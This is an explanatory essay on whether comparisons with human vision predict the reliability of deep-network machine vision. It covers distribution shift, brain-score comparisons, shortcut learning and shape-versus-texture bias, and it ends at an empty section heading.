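# Human perception as a guide to the reliability of machine vision

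## Two arguments from human judgement to machine reliability

Machine vision is the field of computing that deals with extracting information from images, for example to name the object in a photograph or detect a cyclist in a car's camera feed. Most current systems are deep neural networks, which are many-layered mathematical functions whose numerical weights engineers set by training on examples. A hospital or carmaker that wants to use such a system needs to know how reliable it will be, meaning how dependably it will perform across all the conditions of use, including rare ones. Nobody can test every condition in advance, so people tend to judge reliability by comparing the system with a person.

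People infer the reliability of machine vision from human judgement in two ways. Some assume that a network perceives roughly as a human does, and expect it to cope wherever a human would. Others reason that engineers built the system to improve on human judgement and that it has beaten people on tests, so it should be at least as dependable as the people it replaces. The arguments are in tension, since the first depends on the machine resembling people and the second on it outperforming them. But both lead people to expect the machine to cope wherever a human would, and one person can easily hold both.

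Direct evidence that people carry habits from judging one another over to machines comes from language models (networks trained on text) rather than vision. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 judgements. Each respondent estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised or kept the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, respondents kept their estimates. When they did revise, the revisions were consistent enough for a small trained model to predict them from the wording of the questions. When mistakes had serious consequences, the more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because a short exchange had left people overconfident.

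### How a network learns, and what a test measures

A network takes a digital photograph as a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each point in red, green and blue. Each unit in the first layer multiplies some of these numbers by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear rule and passes one number to the next layer. The last layer has one unit for each category (cat, lorry, teapot), and the network's answer is the category whose unit has the highest output. The vocabulary comes from neuroscience, but Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, advise readers to take the "neural" in "neural network" "with more than a grain of salt", since the units leave out most of the dynamics and wiring of real neurons.

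Training begins with arbitrary weights and a large collection of images that people have labelled. A cost function expresses the gap between the network's outputs and the correct labels as a single number. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how much each weight contributed to that number, and the training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The program repeats this over the whole collection many times. The procedure doesn't specify which features of an image the network should use, so the network can learn to use any feature that lowers the error on the training images, including one that no person would think of.

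To check that the network has done more than memorise, engineers hold back some of the labelled images as a test set and count how many it gets right. Written out, the score estimates a weighted sum:

accuracy = Σ p(x) · t(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that image x turns up, and t(x) is 1 if the network labels it correctly and 0 if it does not. Vafa and colleagues use the same expression for the classical way of evaluating a model. Usually the test images come from the same collection as the training images, so p is the training distribution, the population of inputs from which the training examples came. The score is therefore good evidence about further images from that population, but weak evidence about out-of-distribution images, those unlike anything in the population, because their p(x) is zero or close to it and they add little or nothing to the sum. If some kind of image makes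 up 2% of the population, a network that mislabels all of them loses only two percentage points.

In a 2020 article in The Gradient, Borowski and Funke described training a network to decide whether a line drawing contained a closed contour. The network was almost perfect on new images of the same kind, and it also did well when the contours had more edges or were made of curves instead of straight lines. At that point the researchers could have concluded that it had learned the concept of closedness. But when they changed the colour or thickness of the lines, its accuracy fell to almost 50%, which is what guessing would yield. A large loss of accuracy from a change that hardly affects people is called brittleness. A second network, restricted to image patches smaller than the contours, could also do the original task, because the lengths of certain lines indicated whether the drawing contained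 a closed contour.

This is one artificial task, and the same article contains a warning against reading too much into such failures. Earlier researchers had found that small networks could not learn to judge whether two shapes were the same, and others had taken this as a limit on networks in general. Borowski and Funke reported that a larger standard network exceeded 90% on every such task. A bad score from one network can therefore mislead people about other networks, just as a good score can mislead them about performance under other conditions.

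### The argument from likeness

As a set of premises, the first line of thought runs as follows.

1. Human vision is a neural network that stays reliable in new conditions.
2. Deep networks resemble human vision in the respects that make it reliable.
3. Therefore deep networks will stay reliable in new conditions too.

The second premise is appealing largely because modern vision networks descend from models of the visual cortex. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had been recording for hours from a cell in a cat's visual cortex when they slid a black dot into their instrument and the cell, in Hubel's words, "went off like a machine gun" (quoted in *The life of the cortical column*). They later described simple cells, which respond to a bar at a particular angle and place, and complex cells, which respond to the same angle across several nearby places and probably pool the signals of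 several simple cells. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) describes a computer model that stacked artificial versions of both types in layers, so that later layers responded to larger and more complicated patterns. In 1989 a small network of this family learned by backpropagation to read handwritten digits (Lindsay, 2020, *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*). The breakthrough came in 2012 with AlexNet, an eight-layer network with 60 million parameters, described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection to sort images into 1,000 classes. It won that year's ImageNet contest with an error rate of 16.4%, against 25.8% for the previous year's winner. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among five guesses.

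Lindsay takes the 2012 result to show that the basic features neuroscientists had found in the visual system could support vision, given suitable learning algorithms and data. This supports some likeness between the networks and human vision. But the premise is that they are alike in the respects that make human vision reliable, and the networks' biological ancestry is weaker evidence for that. Fukushima borrowed the hierarchy to solve one specific problem, which was that earlier models treated the same pattern in two places as two different patterns. Pooling over nearby positions solved it. There is therefore some reason to expect a network with this arrangement to tolerate shifts in position, but no comparable reason to expect it to tolerate fog or an unusual camera. Fukushima also acknowledged that Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy did not hold in its original form, since physiologists had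 found direct connections that skipped a stage, but he kept it as a sketch of the main flow of information.

Since 2012, engineers have varied the depth, layer types and training procedures of networks chiefly to raise scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Lindsay writes that correspondence with biology "is not a driving factor". Researchers have found that the activity of network units can predict the activity of real neurons, which is evidence of some likeness. But this match could hold on ordinary images even if networks were not as reliable as biological vision.

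The first premise is safer, but it hides a question about where human reliability comes from. Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist, took this up in November 2025 in an interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He called the robustness of people "really staggering", and recalled that as a five-year-old he could already recognise cars well after seeing very little of the world. For vision he allowed that evolution may have supplied much of the ability. If so, part of what makes human sight dependable is a long inheritance that training on labelled photographs does not reproduce, however similar the layers look. (He thought evolution a poorer explanation for people's reliability in mathematics and programming, which are too recent for it to have shaped.)

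### The existence proof

The argument from likeness often appears with a weaker claim that makes it seem more credible. Brains are neural networks of a sort, and they see reliably, so some neural network can see reliably. This existence proof leaves open whether any known training procedure would find such a network.

Sutskever gave a well-known version of the reasoning in Fridman's *Ilya Sutskever*, a podcast episode from 2020. A person can recognise any object in 100 milliseconds, and neurons are slow enough that they fire perhaps ten times in that interval. Ten rounds of firing are a little like ten layers, so a ten-layer artificial network should be able to represent whatever function the brain computes in that time. When a colleague trained a ten-layer network from scratch around 2010, Sutskever concluded that a very big network with plenty of labelled data must succeed.

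The most contestable step is treating an artificial unit as equivalent to a biological neuron. A critic in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, dismisses this as simplistic theorising. Sutskever told Patel that human neurons may do more computation than people think, which would make things harder. If one neuron computes as much as a small network, ten firings correspond to far more than ten layers. This would undermine the estimate of how large a network has to be, but not the claim that a reliable one is possible, since the brain would still be an example.

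Even if we grant the equation, the network that training produces may not be the one that exists in principle. Many different settings of the weights can give the same answers on the training and test images but different answers on other images. Some of those settings may cope with new conditions as a person does. Training selects for low error on the images supplied, and the line-drawing experiment showed that a network can achieve this by using a cue that fails once the line colour changes. Sutskever's success with ImageNet confirmed that training could find weights that did well on more ImageNet photographs, but it did not test whether those weights would cope with new conditions as a person does.

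His later position shows how different the two claims are. In the 2025 interview he said that the way people learn is "a proof that it can be done", and also that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The remarks are consistent because the first is about what is possible and the second about what present methods produce. Someone who wants to predict how a particular scanner or car will behave needs the second kind of claim.

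### The argument from design

The other line of thought makes no appeal to the brain.

1. Engineers build learned systems to exceed human judgement.
2. On tests, the systems do exceed it.
3. A system that beats people on the test beats them in use.
4. Therefore learned systems will be at least as reliable in use as people.

The first premise fairly describes one ambition in the field. Lindsay observes that exceeding human performance is desirable in computer vision, whereas a neuroscientist would count it as a mismatch between model and data. But an ambition proves little by itself, and a machine can exceed people in one respect while falling short in another. Fukushima noted that the text-reading machines of 1980 were already faster than people but "far inferior in the ability of correct recognition". The second premise depends on the human baseline, meaning who the people were and what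 conditions they worked under.

The argument depends most on the third premise. This premise is true if the mix of inputs in use matches the mix in the test and every error does equal harm, because the test score then estimates what the user cares about. If the mixes differ, the premise can be false even for a system that is at least as good on every item. Vafa and colleagues describe one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second is right wherever the first is right, and also on multivariable calculus. A user who sees that the first model is limited gives it only arithmetic, and it makes no mistakes. The same user decides that the second model is good at mathematics and gives it all three subjects. If they come up equally often, a third of its answers are wrong. The user saw the model succeed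 on hard material and trusted it with easier material, which would be sensible with a human mathematician.

Sutskever raised a related worry with Patel. Models do very well on hard evaluations, but their economic effect lags behind. He suspects that developers design training with the evaluations in mind because they want good scores at release. He compared such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but has a less successful career than a talented student who practises for 100 hours. His explanation is speculative and concerns language models, but the same incentive exists wherever people use a benchmark to rank systems.

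### A worked example of rare conditions

An example with invented figures shows how a machine can be unreliable despite a respectable average. Suppose that ordinary conditions make up 98% of use and rare conditions, such as heavy snow, make up the other 2%. A person is right 95% of the time in ordinary conditions and 90% in rare ones, while a machine is right 96% and 40% of the time, respectively.

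Person: 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 90% = 94.9%

Machine: 0.98 × 96% + 0.02 × 40% = 94.88%

Over 10,000 images, the person and the machine make almost the same number of errors, 510 and 512 respectively. But among the 200 rare images, the person makes 20 errors and the machine makes 120. If rare conditions grew to 20% of use, as they might if the operator moved the system to a snowier region, the machine's overall error rate would be more than nine percentage points higher than the person's, even though neither had changed.

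| Share of rare conditions | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 96.0% |
| 2% | 94.9% | 94.88% |
| 20% | 94.0% | 84.8% |

A change in the mix of conditions is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system trained on and those it receives later. The machine gains one point in ordinary conditions and loses fifty in rare ones, so it ranks first overall whenever rare conditions make up less than 1 in 51 of the inputs, or just under 2%. The machine would therefore rank first on a test set gathered mostly in good weather, and that result would be accurate for good weather.

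Improving the machine's score on the same test may not help much when rare conditions become more common. If engineers raised its accuracy in ordinary conditions from 96% to 97% but its accuracy in rare conditions stayed the same, its overall score at the 2% mix would rise to 95.86%, nearly a point above the person's. At the 20% mix, its score would be only 85.6%. To detect the problem, a tester has to score the rare conditions separately and collect enough images of them to measure accuracy reliably. A test of 1,000 images at the original mix would contain about 20 from rare conditions, of which the person would miss two and the machine twelve.

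## Whether deep networks are good models of human vision

The argument from likeness depends on deep networks resembling human vision in the respects that make human vision reliable. Shared ancestry is weak evidence of that, but researchers have also compared networks with brains directly. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that units in networks trained to recognise objects responded to images similarly to neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual pathway that is important for recognising objects. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) describes how this led researchers to treat networks built for engineering as models of biology, and to hope that better engineering would produce better models.

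### Scoring a network against a brain

The experimenter shows an animal a large set of images and records how strongly each neuron fires in response to each one. The experimenter then runs the same images through a network and notes the output of every unit in one layer. For each neuron, a regression finds the weighted sum of unit outputs that best matches the neuron's firing on some of the images:

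predicted firing = w₁a₁(x) + w₂a₂(x) + … + wₙaₙ(x) + b

Here a₁(x) to aₙ(x) are the outputs of the layer's n units for image x, and the regression chooses the weights w and the constant b without changing the network. The experimenter then applies the formula to images left out of the fitting and scores it by how much of the variation in the neuron's firing it accounts for. The experimenter repeats this for every layer and keeps the layer that scores highest.

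Brain-Score is a public leaderboard that applies this method after compressing the unit outputs into fewer dimensions. Anyone can submit a network, and the site tests it against data from dozens of experiments on brains and behaviour.

Two of Yamins's results made the method influential. Networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting the responses of IT neurons. And a network trained only to classify objects predicted those responses better than one trained directly to predict them. This suggested that the need to recognise objects had shaped this part of the brain. If so, engineers who raised a network's accuracy would also be making it more like a primate's visual system, without trying to.

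A high score means that a layer contains information about the neuron's response that a weighted sum can extract. Two systems can arrive at the same information in different ways, and the regression doesn't distinguish between them.

### Prediction without shared mechanisms

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* that this gap undermines the usual claims that deep networks resemble human vision. They borrow an example from Guest and Martin, in which a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock even though the two have entirely different mechanisms.

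Their main experimental evidence comes from work by Marin Dujmović, one of the co-authors, and colleagues, who added a patch of pixels to each training photograph. The patch's position indicated the category, and the network learned to classify by the patches. The researchers then compared the network with recordings from monkey IT using a second common method, representational similarity analysis. This method measures how differently the network responds to each pair of images, does the same for the brain, and correlates the two sets of differences. The researchers could raise or lower the correlation by moving the patches. For some placements, it matched that of networks trained on ImageNet and then on the same photographs without patches. In further work, unpublished when Bowers and colleagues described it, regression scores also rose sharply when the images contained the patches.

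This shows that a high score doesn't establish a shared mechanism. It doesn't show that the networks at the top of the leaderboard work like the one that relied on the patches, since the researchers had to arrange the patches to correspond to the monkeys' responses. But shape and texture go together in ordinary photographs without any arranging, so a network that relies on texture could still predict neurons that respond to shape.

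The regression may also favour some networks for reasons unrelated to biology. Elmoznino and Bonner found that a network predicted monkey and human visual cortex better when its activity varied along more independent directions, even after they controlled for depth, layer size and type of training. More directions give the regression more independent signals to combine when fitting brain activity. Untrained networks, which cannot identify any image, often predict brain activity fairly well too.

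The data are also limited. When Bowers and colleagues examined Brain-Score, its IT ratings came from five studies that used a total of three monkeys and two very similar sets of images. For V1, the first visual area of the cortex, the leaderboard had two benchmarks, with a correlation of only 0.42. One network scored 0.783 on the first, placing it in the top ten, but 0.245 on the second, placing it outside the top 110.

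Averaging also removes information. In one of the IT studies, the experimenters varied the size, position and orientation of the objects, but Brain-Score reduces the results to a single number. A network that predicts the brain well for upright objects and badly for tilted ones can get the same score as one that is mediocre for both. Finding the conditions in which a network stops resembling the brain requires separate scores, as in the earlier example of heavy snow.

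Bowers and colleagues want researchers to change one property of the images at a time and check whether people and networks react the same way. They say that networks account for almost no findings from the psychology of vision by this standard. They also argue that evolution rarely produces a perceptual system in response to a single pressure, so a system optimised only to classify photographs may never acquire the rules of thumb people use to work out what is in front of them.

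Behavioral and Brain Sciences published the article by Bowers and colleagues with commentaries. Golan and colleagues (2023) stated one of the main objections in the title of their commentary, *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language for expressing computational hypotheses*. On this view, a failure counts against one particular network, and researchers can respond by changing its structure, data or training goal. James DiCarlo, Yamins and others argued that a scientific account of vision needs models that take images as input, so that everyone can test them on the same ones. This argument has some force, because Bowers and colleagues concede that psychological models typically cannot identify objects in natural images. In their response to the commentaries, they agreed that networks would be important for modelling vision but maintained that many claims of similarity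 to human vision were unjustified.

The first objection is a good defence of networks as a research programme, but it weakens the argument from likeness. If networks can express many hypotheses about vision, a buyer can infer very little about whether a scanner sees as people do from the fact that it contains a deep network.

Wichmann and Geirhos distinguish tools from models. A tool is a means to an end, whereas a model is a concrete version of a theory and is interesting in its own right. Scientists routinely use linear regression as a tool, for example, without supposing that it describes how the thing they are studying works. Wichmann and Geirhos also separate statistical models, which are meant to give the right output for each input, from mechanistic models, which are meant to capture the causes. They regard deep networks as excellent tools but at best statistical models of vision,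 because current methods don't explain which parts of a network produce its decisions. Overall, they judged networks "promising—but not yet adequate" as models of how people recognise objects.

They also concede that a simple mechanistic model may never predict something as complicated as human vision. But the distinction matters when forecasting reliability. If a network and a person share the causes of their success, there is reason to expect the network to succeed where the person does, including in new conditions. A network that only gives the same outputs as people on the images researchers have tried may not match them on other images.

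### How people and networks learn to see

Networks usually learn from large collections of still images. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million, and CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with text, learned from 400 million. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, point out that children, by contrast, see relatively few objects and places, but see them densely and in great visual variety. Children also get depth information from having two eyes and a sense of their own movement from the inner ear.

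Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 on distorted photographs. The four- to six-year-olds already did better than networks trained on ImageNet. The researchers also estimated how many images the children had seen, and concluded that they had become robust to distortion with relatively little data compared with the networks. This makes it unlikely that people cope with distortion simply because they have seen so much of it.

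If the child's advantage came from the material it learns from, engineers could record that material and train networks on it. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) tried this with BabyView, 863 hours of video from cameras worn by young children. They trained two kinds of vision-language model, a network that learns from images and text together. One kind learned to give a picture and its matching words similar internal codes, and the other learned to write captions. For comparison, they trained the same designs on roughly equal amounts of material from cameras worn by adults, instructional videos and captioned photographs.

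The four sources differ in how closely the words match the pictures. A caption describes its photograph, but a parent may talk about lunch while the child looks at the floor. To measure this, Lin and colleagues used an existing network to rate how well each picture fitted its words. They then shuffled the words, rated the new pairs, and compared the two sets of ratings. A score of 0 means that the real pairs matched no better than random ones, and 1 is the maximum. In the test afterwards, each network had to match words and sentences to pictures, using vocabulary from its own training material. Guessing would give a score of 50%.

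| Training material | Match between words and pictures | Accuracy, matching network | Accuracy, captioning network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video from children's cameras | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Video from adults' cameras | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional video | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

The researchers mismatched a growing share of the captions to check that the matching was responsible. The first network's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 61.2% when three-quarters of the captions were wrong, and to 48.8% when all were.

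The networks learned almost nothing about words from BabyView, although infants learn from similar material. At ten waking hours a day, 863 hours is under three months of a child's life, so the networks were trained on less than a toddler has seen. But the captioned photographs were no more plentiful, so quantity alone cannot explain the gap between the rows. Lin and colleagues suspect that infants use signals the networks did not, such as where a speaker is looking or pointing, what was in view a moment ago, and what happens when the child acts on an object. The test shows that training current networks on a child's input is not enough to produce a child's abilities, but it measured the connection between words and pictures, not robustness to fog or blur.

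Deep networks also differ from the brain in their wiring. Later visual areas in the brain send signals back to earlier ones, and neurons within an area influence one another, whereas a standard vision network passes signals in one direction. Engineers have built networks with such recurrent connections, but Linsley and colleagues note that these networks are hard to run at large scale. They also think a conventional network might learn the same strategies from the right data and training goal.

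Comparisons of training goals usually have a flaw, which is that the networks also differ in structure, size and data. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, held those constant. Discriminative training teaches a network the probability of a label y given an image x. Generative training teaches it which images are probable in the first place. The two goals add up to a single quantity:

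log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

The researchers put the two terms on a comparable scale, weighted the first by 1 − α and the second by α, and trained 11 networks with α running from 0 to 1. They compared the networks with people in six ways, including judgements of how glossy a surface looks, uncertainty about ambiguous pictures, and the parts of an image that matter for recognising it. In every comparison, the most human-like network had an intermediate α, often around 0.5. This is a reason to doubt that training for accuracy alone leads to human-like vision. Most classifiers in use have had such purely discriminative training at some stage.

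### What makes a comparison fair

Some apparent differences between people and networks come from the way experimenters test them. The psychologist Chaz Firestone drew attention to this in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Competence is what a system knows or can do in principle, and performance is what it does on a given occasion. A fluent speaker who stumbles over a sentence when tired still knows the language. Similarly, a network may fail because of an awkward input format, and a person may fail because the eye cannot resolve a fine detail. Firestone advised giving both comparable constraints before concluding that they see differently.

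Wichmann and Geirhos followed such a rule in their experiments. They showed each picture for 200 milliseconds, about as long as a single glance, and immediately covered it with a pattern of noise. This limited the time for signals to travel back through the brain, a process that a one-directional network cannot imitate. Participants also had to answer quickly, so the experiments measured what they saw rather than what they could work out.

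The choice of test images can strongly affect a comparison between people and networks. Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs down to the smallest pieces that people could still recognise. When they cropped slightly more, people's recognition dropped sharply, but that of early networks did not. However, they had chosen the pieces according to people's performance. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021), Funke and colleagues instead found the smallest pieces that a network could recognise, and the network's accuracy also dropped sharply when these were cropped further. They also advise researchers to test whether a mechanism is necessary for a task or merely sufficient, and to check a finding on images unlike the ones that produced it, as in the closed-contour experiment.

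The philosopher Cameron Buckner makes a broader complaint in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2023). He argues that critics often compare machines with an idealised human, so they treat a network's mistake as evidence of incompetence but overlook a similar mistake by a person. The complaint has some basis. In one study, people picked the odd one out of three pictures from broadly different categories, and a single person agreed with the majority of the others only 61.92% of the time.

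Fairness of this kind matters most to someone who wants to know whether two systems work alike. A hospital needs to know how well a network performs in use. If the network misses a tumour because its input format discards fine detail, its underlying competence does not help the patient. A carefully matched laboratory test can therefore support a claim about mechanism but still be the wrong basis for deciding whether to purchase a network.

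### Whether greater likeness brings greater robustness

One way to test the argument from likeness is to make networks more human-like and see whether they become more robust. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues did this in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025). They suspected that networks represent similarities between close relatives, such as breeds of dog, better than they represent broad relationships, such as dogs and fish both being animals.

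They began with THINGS, a collection of human odd-one-out choices among pictures of 1,854 objects. A network represents each picture as a list of numbers, x. The researchers took a large network and learned a matrix W and a vector b that adjusted these lists, so that the similarity between two pictures fitted people's choices and how uncertain people were:

similarity(i, j) = (Wxᵢ + b) · (Wxⱼ + b)

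This "teacher" network agreed with people on 61.7% of the choices held back from training. The highest possible agreement was 66.67%, because people disagreed with one another. The researchers used the teacher to label new sets of three ImageNet photographs, which gave them far more examples than they could have collected from volunteers. They then retrained several other networks to reproduce the teacher's similarities, penalizing each network for moving too far from its original weights.

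The researchers collected new judgements from 473 people to measure the effect of retraining. For pictures from broadly different categories, the networks had matched the majority choice between 36.09% and 57.38% of the time before retraining, when guessing would yield 33%. Afterwards they all scored between 65.70% and 68.56%, above the 61.92% for a single person. Retraining also changed the networks' internal organisation. One network had placed lizards close to some plants and fruit that shared their colours, textures or backgrounds, but after retraining it placed lizards nearer to other animals.

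Robustness also improved. When the networks learned new categories from one labelled example each, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 cases. All the networks did better on tests where the training and test photographs showed different subtypes of the same class. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that networks tend to misread and people handle better, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe the gains as comparable to those of methods designed for robustness.

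This is good evidence that human judgements contain information that networks can use. But a before-and-after comparison alone cannot show how much of the gain came from human-likeness, because the students also learned from a large and capable teacher. The procedure also taught the networks which kinds of things belong together, which may not help them much with a picture blurred by rain. The researchers caution that perfect likeness to humans may be undesirable, since human judgement is also flawed.

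Linsley and colleagues instead trained networks to rely on the parts of photographs that people in an online game had marked as important for recognising the object. The networks' sensitivity to adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool them, became more human-like, and their match with the inferior temporal cortex (IT) improved.

On Brain-Score, networks became better at predicting the responses of neurons in inferior temporal (IT) cortex until they reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, when they explained roughly half of the variation in those responses. Beyond that point, more accurate networks have tended to predict IT less well. Linsley and colleagues found a similar reversal when they tested hundreds of networks from a standard library on other recordings. In that library, 111 networks matched the accuracy of a small group of people on a relabelled version of ImageNet,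 and four exceeded it. One of those four, EVA-02 (2023), predicted IT no better than MobileNetV3 (2019).

If brain prediction is a poor measure of likeness, its decline also calls for caution, because a falling score could reflect a change in how well the regression exploits a network rather than in how the network sees. The game provides separate evidence that the regions important to the networks also matched those important to people less closely as accuracy rose past a certain point, and that the more accurate networks used backgrounds and even watermarks. This agrees with the neural result, although Wichmann and Geirhos warn that heatmaps of important regions don't yet explain what a network has learned. On some other measures, including patterns of errors, likeness has grown with accuracy.

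Studies of depth avoid some of these difficulties because instruments can measure the true distance. Kubota and Fukiage (2025), in *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness*, compared people with 69 networks that estimate distance from a single photograph. About 3,000 people judged distances in 652 street scenes and 654 indoor scenes, at 16 points in each. The researchers subtracted the part of each estimate that followed the true distance and compared the remaining errors. When they split the participants into two groups, the groups' errors correlated at about 0.89 outdoors and 0.92 indoors, so people make much the same mistakes. Most networks' errors resembled people's to some extent, but much less than people's errors resembled each other's.

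The most human-like networks had intermediate accuracy. The most accurate ones made errors similar to each other's but different from people's. Networks' human-likeness scores outdoors correlated only weakly with their scores indoors (0.28), so human-likeness was not a stable property of a network. In depth perception, accuracy and human-likeness can differ because people tend to see distant things as closer than they are. Giving a car's network that bias would make it more human-like but less accurate.

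In judging the shape of solid objects, by contrast, one network is both accurate and human-like. Bonnen and colleagues tested VGGT, a network that learns to predict camera positions and the distance to each surface from several pictures of a scene. These signals resemble what people get from moving around with two eyes. Each trial of the test used two pictures of one object from different angles and a third picture of another object, and the task was to pick out the third. VGGT had no training on this task. The researchers gave it the pictures in pairs and counted as its choice the picture whose pairs produced the lowest confidence in the depth estimates.

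VGGT scored 83.0% on a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect, and the more than 300 human participants scored 78.9%. The difference was not statistically significant. DINOv2, which was trained on single images and serves as VGGT's first stage, scored 28.5%. The same trials were hard for both VGGT and people. Human accuracy was 63.0% on the trials where the network was least confident and 92.5% where it was most confident. VGGT's internal processing also predicted how long people took to answer.

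This is partly the kind of evidence that Bowers and colleagues asked for, because the test varied the viewing angle and the similarity of the objects, and the network matched people on difficulty and timing as well as average accuracy. It also suggests that learning from several viewpoints matters, although VGGT differs from DINOv2 in its extra layers and training data as well as its training objective. The match between the network and people was on the shapes of single objects in pictures, so a carmaker can infer little from it about how well the same network would work in fog or with a dirty lens.

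## Shape, texture and the cues networks rely on

VGGT judged the shapes of single objects about as well as people did. Most networks, however, have learned from labelled photographs, in which an object's outline, surface and surroundings usually suggest the same label. As with the closed contours, a high score on similar images doesn't show which cue a network uses.

### Why training produces shortcuts

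A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in other conditions. In the usual example, most of the photographs used to train a network to recognise cows come from pastures, so the network can reduce its training error by detecting either the animal or the grass.

The standard cost function for training a classifier is:

cost = −(1/N) Σ log q(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is one of the N training images, yᵢ is its label, and q(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the network assigns to that label. The loss depends only on these probabilities, so training rewards the network equally whether it uses the cow's body, which will still be there in another country, or the grass, which may not be.

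Suppose a collection includes 1,000 photographs of cows, 950 of which show grass, and no other photograph in the collection does. A network that answers "cow" whenever it detects grass is right about 950 of the cow photographs. A network that relies on the animal's body might also be right about 950, if fences hide too much of the cow in the other 50. If both networks are equally confident, they have the same loss on these photographs, so training has no basis for favouring the second. Training may even favour the first, because a broad patch of green is easier to detect than a body that can stand, lie down or face the camera.

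On a test set from the same source, both networks would score 95%, but on a beach the first would miss every cow. Ten times as many photographs from the same pastures wouldn't separate the two cues. The engineers would need cows in other places, and pastures without cows. (Networks that read X-rays have learned comparable cues, such as signs of which hospital took the picture.)

Texture is a subtler case because an elephant's skin is part of the elephant. Texture is a dependable cue in a sharp photograph but a poor one when rain or distance removes the fine detail. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) suspected that training on ImageNet encourages networks to rely on it. (CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, descend from Fukushima's network and apply the same small filters all over an image.) They pointed to BagNets, which can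 combine information only within small squares of the image. A BagNet's five best guesses included the correct label for 70.0% of ImageNet's test photographs with squares 9 pixels wide, and for 86.4% with squares 33 pixels wide. ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network without this restriction, reached 92.9%. A network can therefore label most of the photographs correctly by this five-guess measure without using the overall shape of objects.

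### Setting shape against texture

An experimenter can find out which cue a network uses by showing it images in which the cues conflict. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) filled the silhouettes of 40 objects, each with the surface of a different object, and showed them to VGG-19, a network trained on ImageNet. The network's first choice matched the shape for only 5 of the 40, and the correct label for the shape ranked 209th on average. Shape counted for more than texture with man-made and rigid objects, but texture counted for more with animals.

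To compare networks directly with people, Geirhos and colleagues first tested them on plain black silhouettes and drawings of edges. The networks did much worse than people on both. But they had trained on photographs, so they might have failed because these kinds of pictures were unfamiliar. The researchers therefore designed a test in which every image had both a shape and a texture.

1. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, covering 16 everyday categories such as cat, car and elephant. For man-made things, a texture picture often showed many copies of the object, such as a mass of bottles. They used only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly.
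2. A style-transfer algorithm combined an object with a texture from another category. It adjusts an image until the layout matches one picture and the fine-grained statistics match the other. One result was a cat with an elephant's skin. There were 1,280 images in all.
3. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a pattern of noise, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture and told participants that there was no right answer. The networks classified the same images, and the researchers translated their ImageNet labels into the 16 categories.
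4. The researchers set aside answers that matched neither cue and calculated how often the remaining answers followed shape:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The researchers then tested whether the training images were responsible. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which largely preserved the object's shape but made its surface useless for identifying it. The BagNet with 9-pixel squares scored only 10.0% on these pictures even after training on them, so local patches were no longer enough. A ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81% when trained on the repainted pictures and 22% when trained on ordinary photographs, so the difference came from the data.

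Less drastic changes to the training images also help. Katherine Hermann, Ting Chen and Simon Kornblith found in 2020 that networks relied mostly on shape after training with gentler cropping and random changes of colour, blur and noise, a technique called data augmentation. *On the dynamic evolution of CLIP texture–shape bias* (2025) describes vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from all of them, as relying on shape more than convolutional networks do. Larger scale has also brought networks' reliance on shape closer to that of humans. In 2023, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues reported a score of 87% for a vision transformer with 22 billion weights.

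### Doubts about the shape-bias score

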